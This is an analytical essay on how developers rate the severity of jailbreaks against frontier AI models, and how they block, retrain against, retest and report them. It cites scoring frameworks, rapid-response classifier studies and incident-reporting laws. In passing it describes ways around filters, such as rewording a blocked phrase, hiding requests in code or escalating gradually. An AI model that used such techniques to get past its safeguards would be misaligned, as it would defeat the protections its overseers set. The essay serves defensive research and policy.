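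0DIN, the company that had 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5 on its first day, uses a formula to rank techniques that researchers submit for rewards. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* calculates a score out of 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*Q*)

Here *V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique breaks, *M* is the share of tested models, *S* is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works, and *Q* is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's published example, a technique works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average quality of 80%. The four terms come to 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, so the score is 6.95.

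The formula has no term for what attackers could already do without the model. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) explains that the quality score measures how much prohibited content a model produces. Instructions that anyone could copy from a library book would therefore score as high as equally detailed unpublished instructions.

The score also gives no extra weight to the most capable models. Suppose a technique works perfectly, on every subject, but only on the strongest of 31 models from five vendors. It would score about 6.5, less than the technique in 0DIN's example, even if the strongest model could plan a cyberattack and the other 30 could barely write a phishing e-mail. 0DIN's emphasis on reach is reasonable for a company deciding which submissions to pay for first, because a technique that works on many vendors' models concerns all of them. But a government deciding whether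 to restrict one model would learn little from the score.

| Scale | What raters assess | Gain over existing tools | How they reach a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Yes; a gain of zero ends the scoring | Add the scores, then raise the level if necessary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Capability gain, scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery | Yes; it limits the rating in both directions | Score each from 0 to 3, within the floor and ceiling |
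| CNAS | Universality, depth, unlocks, diffusion | Yes, as part of "unlocks" | Officials weigh the four axes |
| 0DIN | Vendors, models, subjects, quality of answers | No | Weighted sum out of 10 |

### One jailbreak on both industry scales

Suppose a researcher spends four months on a technique that gets a model to find a serious, previously unknown flaw in the software that runs most online bookshops and write a working exploit for it. No other tool can find this flaw, but the technique fails on every other flaw she tries. Using it takes no skill, because she only pastes one message and the model does the rest. She tells only the developer.

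A reasonable rater might give it these scores.

| What the rater assesses | Anthropic's scale | The Forum's scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the maximum | 3, the maximum | The model does expert work that no existing tool can do, and thousands of shops are exposed |
| Breadth or scope | 0 | 1 | The technique works on only one flaw |
| Ease of use | Full score | 3, the maximum | One pasted message produces the exploit |
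| Ease of finding the technique | 0 | 0 | It took an expert four months, and she has kept it secret |

Another rater might fairly score scope as 0 or 2 instead of 1, because Kumari describes this component as how "broad or powerful" the unlocked capability is, and the one here is powerful but very narrow.

On Anthropic's scale, the two zeros bring the total well below the maximum. A careful rater would probably raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so, even when the technique is narrow. On the Forum's scale, the maximum gain already keeps the rating from falling too low, so nobody has to remember to adjust it. The Forum's approach seems better for this case, because a tired rater may accept whatever level the total gives.

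Suppose someone leaks the message to a forum a month later. The score for finding it goes from zero to the maximum on both scales, although the model hasn't changed. A severity rating therefore needs a date, and the developer has to revise it when circumstances change. The capability gain may also have disappeared by then, if the makers of the shop software have fixed the flaw and every security scanner looks for it.

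### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates that last possibility with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Java logging software that companies worldwide used, which became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding the flaw, and rates how serious the jailbreak would be at different dates.

If someone used a jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the scoring would stop at CJS-0. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker something new then and received a more serious level. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the baseline, meaning what attackers could do without the jailbreak, has changed. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because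 the rater is making a new calculation against today's tools rather than overruling an old one.

Raters who measure from a moving baseline could excuse steadily worse outputs as all models improve. Suppose a novice needs 100 hours to write a working exploit with existing tools. A jailbreak of one company's new model cuts this to 80 hours, and a rater calls the gain small. That model's help then becomes part of the baseline. A jailbreak of the next company's model cuts the time by another fifth, to 64 hours, and the rater again calls the gain small. After ten such releases the novice needs about 11 hours, even though nobody has reported a serious jailbreak.

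Developers can reply that a severity rating is only meant to help them decide what to do about one jailbreak. A repair achieves little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, as with the flaws in Amazon's report. A fixed baseline would also stop being useful for this purpose. If current models were compared with the tools of 2021, a large share of their jailbreaks might get the highest score, and a developer couldn't tell which to fix first.

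That is a good reason to use a moving baseline for setting priorities, but it doesn't answer the worry about the ten releases, because someone also has to track the total change. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares a model's biological help with the tools available in 2021, so a fixed date can work, at least for deciding when a developer needs safeguards. A rater could record two gains for each serious jailbreak, one against today's tools to guide the repair and one against a fixed year to show regulators how much the whole industry had changed since then. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach, and the Forum's new framework would be a natural place to settle it.

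Raters also need a rule about what belongs in the baseline. If the same jailbreak works on two companies' models, each company could argue that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because attackers can get the same help from the other, and neither would have to fix anything. Anthropic's examples of existing tools include scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable publicly deployed resources, but Anthropic doesn't specify in its description of the axis whether a rival's jailbroken model counts. It would be sensible to count another model only if it gives the help without a jailbreak, or if its weights are public and nobody can withdraw it. Raters would occasionally overrate a jailbreak under this rule, but they wouldn't be judging every model against the worst-protected one on the market.

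### When developers grade their own models

Anthropic's rule that raters can only raise a level applies after someone has scored the four axes, so it doesn't stop a company from playing down a jailbreak of its own model in those scores. The most important judgement comes first, when the rater decides whether existing tools could do the same thing. If the rater decides they could, the capability gain is zero and no other score matters. Anthropic and the White House would have disagreed about Fable 5 on this question.

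The discoverability axis creates another bad incentive. If a confidential technique scores zero, a company can lower the rating by getting the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement may make the jailbreak less dangerous for a while, but it doesn't stop someone else from finding it.

Still, developers have to make the first assessment. They can run the model without its safeguards, compare the answers and search their logs for signs that anyone has used the technique, and they may need a rating within hours. A shared scale also makes a self-interested rating easier to challenge. Critics can check little when a company only calls a jailbreak "minor", but if it rates the gain as zero and names the tools that could do the same thing, anyone with the report can test that claim by running those tools.

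An outside body could therefore check the developer's rating instead of replacing it. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency assess severity themselves. Both would need to know what other companies' models can do. Axios reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for assessing frontier models' capabilities. Classified comparisons would help officials, but the public would have to trust the government's rating instead of the company's. Officials should also check a random sample of the jailbreaks that companies rate as harmless, since a company that wanted to hide a serious jailbreak would give it that rating.

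Before anyone relies on either industry scale, several people should independently rate the same jailbreaks. If Anthropic, Google and a government tester rate the same report Low, Medium and Critical, they still don't have a common language. The Forum's planned tests of version 1.0 would be a good opportunity for this, particularly if each company had to rate jailbreaks of its competitors' models as well as its own.

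### Why biology needs a different scale

Neither industry scale is presented as covering biological weapons, but people will be tempted to use one for them because the same companies also have to judge biological jailbreaks. Some of the scoring would give dangerous results if applied to those jailbreaks.

A hacker who can attack only one flaw is usually less dangerous than one who can attack hundreds, so it makes sense to give a narrow cyber jailbreak a lower severity score. But help with a single weapon may be enough for a catastrophe if it uses a pathogen that spreads from person to person. Lowering the score because the jailbreak works for only one such pathogen would understate the danger.

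The Log4Shell example also applies poorly to pathogens. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell is harmless today partly because publication let defenders find and repair the flaw. Publishing a method for making a pathogen more dangerous doesn't repair anything. The method would still become part of the baseline, so a later jailbreak that revealed it would add little, but the world would be less safe than before publication. A low rating would correctly reflect how little the jailbreak added, but it would be very misleading about the danger.

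The comparison is also harder to make. In cybersecurity, a tester can measure the gain by running another model on the same code and checking whether it finds the same flaw. Nobody can responsibly test a weapon recipe by making the weapon, so raters would have to rely on experts' opinions or on studies of how well people perform harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. Ease of weaponisation would mean something different too, because pasting a prompt may be the easiest part of a job that requires materials, equipment and practice in a laboratory.

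Supporters of a common approach can reasonably answer that these are problems with the scoring rules, not the questions. How much a jailbreak adds, how widely it works and how many people could use it also matter for biology. CNAS didn't limit its axes to cyber, and its definition of a universal jailbreak mentions chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already lets one sufficiently dangerous answer raise a level, however narrow the technique, and the Forum's floor has a similar effect. A biological scale could go further and rate any substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon High or Critical, using the other scores only to choose between the two.

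## Fixing a published jailbreak and checking the fix

Anyone can copy a published jailbreak, so the developer has to act quickly. But a hurried fix may stop only the exact prompt that people are copying, so it makes sense to block that prompt first and train a more careful fix afterwards. The table gives a sensible order of steps for the bookshop after a customer posts the quiz request that gets its assistant to reveal endings.

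| Step | What the bookshop does |
|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the report | Staff send the posted request 50 times to the same version of the assistant and count the endings it reveals |
| 2. Test variants and other models | They reword the request, ask for other games, and try the shop's other assistants |
| 3. Search the logs | They look for customers who used the trick before it became public |
| 4. Apply a temporary block | They stop requests that closely resemble the posted one |
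| 5. Train a lasting repair | They retrain the classifier on many versions of the trick and on harmless quizzes |
| 6. Retest with fresh attackers | People who took no part in the repair try to get endings |
| 7. Measure new false positives | Staff count the harmless requests that the assistant now blocks |
| 8. Inform those affected | They tell the customer who found the trick, the publishers, and other shops with similar assistants |
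| 9. Add the case to permanent tests | They rerun these attacks and harmless quizzes on every later version |

The steps can overlap. If hundreds of customers are already copying the request, the shop shouldn't finish searching its logs before blocking it.

### How far the jailbreak reaches

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so one failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak doesn't disprove the report. Staff need the model version and settings that the finder used, and should repeat the prompt many times.

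They also need to know whether the technique works on other harmful requests. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks this automatically. It separates the wording that gets past the safeguards from the harmful request, attaches that wording to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while a regularly retrained filter missed 0.2%. But the method caught some new kinds of attack that the filter missed, so it is useful for finding cases for staff to examine.

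The developer should try the jailbreak on its other models too, including any weaker model that answers blocked requests, and privately warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

Staff can search the logs for the posted text first and then for its variants. They have to read the replies as well as the requests, because one detailed answer may matter more than a hundred failed attempts. They can also use the real examples they find as training data for the fix. Finding nothing doesn't prove that nobody used the jailbreak, since the developer may not keep some customers' conversations.

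### The temporary block

The quickest way to block a published jailbreak is often a text filter that looks for distinctive phrases. It can stop people who paste a prompt from a forum, but it works badly if the jailbreak uses ordinary words. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, the request behind the Fable 5 suspension was just those three words. A filter for that phrase would constantly block ordinary requests from programmers, and an attacker could get past it by writing "repair" instead of "fix".

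When a published jailbreak uses ordinary wording, the developer can temporarily widen the classifier's safety margin for that subject or send the affected requests to a weaker model. Either measure causes more false positives, so it should have an expiry date and a named person who decides whether to renew it.

Even an imperfect block can help a lot. In the earlier invented example, a published jailbreak let 5,400 people a year, or about 15 a day, succeed at misuse. If a lasting repair took ten days, about 148 people would succeed in the meantime. A temporary block that started after one day and stopped 90% of the misuse from then on would reduce this to about 28.

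### Training a repair from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few of them. The researchers used six known kinds of attack, such as hiding a request in code or leading up to it gradually, and started with as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each kind that made other harmful requests. In the most successful of five defences, the researchers trained a classifier on these imitations and an equal number of harmless requests.

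They tested it with three language models, including GPT-4o. The familiar attacks used the same techniques on new harmful requests, while the unfamiliar ones changed the technique, for instance by using a different code. After one example of each kind, the attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6% for familiar attacks and 93.6% for unfamiliar ones.

Using all the imitations lowered the average success rate across both groups of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. After one example, text filters also reduced the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they were much weaker against unfamiliar ones. This supports using a text filter as a temporary block and a trained classifier as the lasting fix.

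These results are encouraging, but real attackers are probably harder to stop. Peng and colleagues chose the unfamiliar variants themselves, whereas an attacker can study the repaired system and look for a variant that beats it. The researchers acknowledge that people who know how the repair works may find ways around it. They also took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so refusals may increase more for other users than they did in the test.

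Later work strongly supports continuing to update the classifier. Piet and colleagues trained a filter on one month of jailbreaks and found that the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining the filter weekly on its own labels, instead of new human ones, cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3% while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. This worked because the public jailbreaks in their 2023 data changed gradually. If the filter mistook a completely new technique for a harmless request, it would then be trained on that wrong label.

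*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers at an interval the user chooses, such as weekly or monthly. This could be good routine maintenance, but a jailbreak posted the day after a weekly update could spread for six days before the next one.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster system that the Chinese security company Sangfor uses commercially. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training examples, and the system retrains a small filter. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 hours when staff did most of the work. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, some of them jailbreaks and others harmful subjects that the filter hadn't covered.

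The system's only failure was against an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. The system also handles only single requests and replies, not long conversations. Sangfor sells the filter and its staff helped write the paper, so an outside test would be valuable. Still, the results suggest that a developer with a prepared system can often train a fix in about a day.

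### A repair that works only on the published wording

Suppose the bookshop retrains its classifier on copies of the posted quiz request. Testers then collect attacks that worked on the old version and try them on the new one.

| Attacks | Worked before the repair | Still work after it | Share still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| The posted request, used for different novels | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| The same request in other words | 200 | 58 | 29% |
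| Requests for other games | 200 | 117 | 58.5% |

The shop could truthfully say that it now blocks the posted request 99.6% of the time, but a customer who rewords the request will probably succeed within a few attempts. A combined success rate for all the attacks would also be misleading, because it depends on how often testers repeat the easiest test. Here, 179 of 1,400 attacks still work, or about 13%. If the shop had tested the posted request 10,000 times with the same failure rate, the combined figure would have been about 2%.

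A tester needs only a few reworded requests to detect this problem. If each has an independent 29% chance of working, trying nine gives about a 95% chance that at least one will work. The rewordings must have worked on the old version, because an attack that always failed can't show whether the repair helped. They should also come from people who haven't seen the training examples. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its July repair of Fable 5 doesn't cover such rewordings.

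The shop should also test harmless quizzes. If the old version blocked 5 out of 500 and the new one blocks 140, the classifier has probably learned to recognise quizzes instead of attempts to get endings. The shop can then add harmless quizzes and other harmful games to the training data, again holding back one kind of game for the final test.

Ming and colleagues include harmless requests written in the same disguise as the attacks, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the disguise itself. In one case, their original filter caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. The repaired filter caught nearly 98% of the harmful requests and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless ones. A developer who counted only missed attacks would hardly have noticed the improvement.

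New attackers should then get time to adapt their attacks to the fix, and they need to attack the version the public will use. Briefly checking the settings beforehand could prevent a configuration problem like the one that kept the AI Security Institute from confirming the fixes to GPT-5.5.

### Keeping the repair in place

A later update can undo a repair, so developers use regression tests, which rerun old failures whenever the system changes. The bookshop's permanent tests should contain the posted request, several rewordings, other games and harmless quizzes. Staff should hide some of these tests from the people who train the classifier.

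Under Sangfor's rule, a repaired filter can go into service only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system writes new training data. After a second failure, a person takes over.

The rule compares each filter only with the version before it, so protection against an old threat could fall by nearly 5 points each round, or almost 20 over four rounds. This didn't happen in the published results. The score for the first jailbreak the system repaired was 96.65 at the time and 96.24 five rounds later. It would still be sensible to add a fixed minimum score for every old threat.

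Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each new threat. Otherwise, attackers might be able to corrupt the training data with misleading traffic. This protection seems well worth the two hours of staff time.

### Matching the response to the severity

Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so its plan for Fable 5 depends partly on detecting successful attacks and shutting them down quickly.

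Anthropic lets raters raise a jailbreak's severity when a repair would take too long, and a developer could similarly respond more strongly then. The following table uses Anthropic's four severity levels above zero, but the responses and times are only suggestions.

| Severity | First response | If a repair will take too long |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Add examples to the next routine retraining | Keep watching for more serious uses |
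| Medium | Apply a temporary block within days | Widen the safety margin for the affected subject |
| High | Apply a temporary block within hours | Limit the affected capability to verified users |
| Critical | Act immediately, with staff working around the clock | Withdraw the capability, or the whole model if nothing narrower works |

Peng and colleagues warn that rapid repair may be inadequate when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. Rapid repair is more useful when an attacker needs many exchanges, because the developer has time to interrupt the attack. If a jailbreak reveals a usable weapon design, the developer should therefore restrict access before investigating the details. Withdrawing the whole model is justified only if a narrower restriction won't work, because defenders would lose access to it too.

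Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. It has also announced a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. Both commitments are useful, but the company decides when it has confirmed the severity and sets no deadline for confirming it. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A technique that could do this should get the same response before anyone uses it.

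OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't set a deadline for fixing a known jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that an independent clearinghouse could give regulators a basis for mandatory deadlines. They also dispute Google's claim that such fixes require long-term work, because some methods can block a class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Research on rapid repair supports their view for many jailbreaks, but Sangfor's failure with one language is a good reason to allow exceptions.

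### When the law requires an incident report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says these include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) defines catastrophic risks as certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

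A working jailbreak therefore doesn't usually qualify by itself. The developer probably has no duty to tell the state about a jailbreak that a researcher reports privately and nobody has misused, but it probably does if criminals use the same jailbreak in an attack that causes $2 billion in damage. A developer may discover the link between a jailbreak and an attack only when it searches its logs, so its lawyers should see serious findings straight away.

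Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, as Sidley notes, but a report won't necessarily warn other developers or users. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the office publishes its findings only as an anonymised yearly summary for the governor and legislature (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). It is also unclear what consequences the reports will have, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

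Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act counts an incident that causes a single death as serious, so misuse of a jailbreak could require a report in Europe at a much lower level of harm than in California. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents when it takes effect in January 2027.

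Anthropic's promise to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks goes further than these duties, because it could cover ones that have caused no harm.

### What a repair can't reach

A developer can fix only the copies of a model that it controls. If it has released the weights, it can publish a safer version and warn companies that host the old one. Those companies can then add filters for their own customers, but anyone who has downloaded the old weights can keep using them without the new safeguards. So the developer has to consider likely jailbreaks before releasing the weights.

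iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tests, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. For example, attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of its prompt injection tests. Those tests used planted instructions, not users seeking help with weapons, but the result is a good reason for companies that host open-weight models to test them and add their own protections.

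Attackers can also move to another company's model. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several, until they give up, attract attention or find a weak one. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 but none of Claude Fable 5. Making Fable 5 harder to jailbreak wouldn't stop an attacker who could get the same help from Grok 4.5. The added protection would matter much more for help that only Fable 5 could provide.

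The same problem limits what a government can achieve by withdrawing one model. Techzine reports that Moussouris warned the controls on Fable 5 would hurt defenders more than attackers, because open-weight and Chinese models remained available.

Developers can reduce the problem by sharing their fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse could securely host shared datasets for training classifiers. A company with weaker safeguards could then block a technique soon after a competitor discovered it. The clearinghouse would have to guard these datasets as closely as the jailbreak reports and check that each company had used them.
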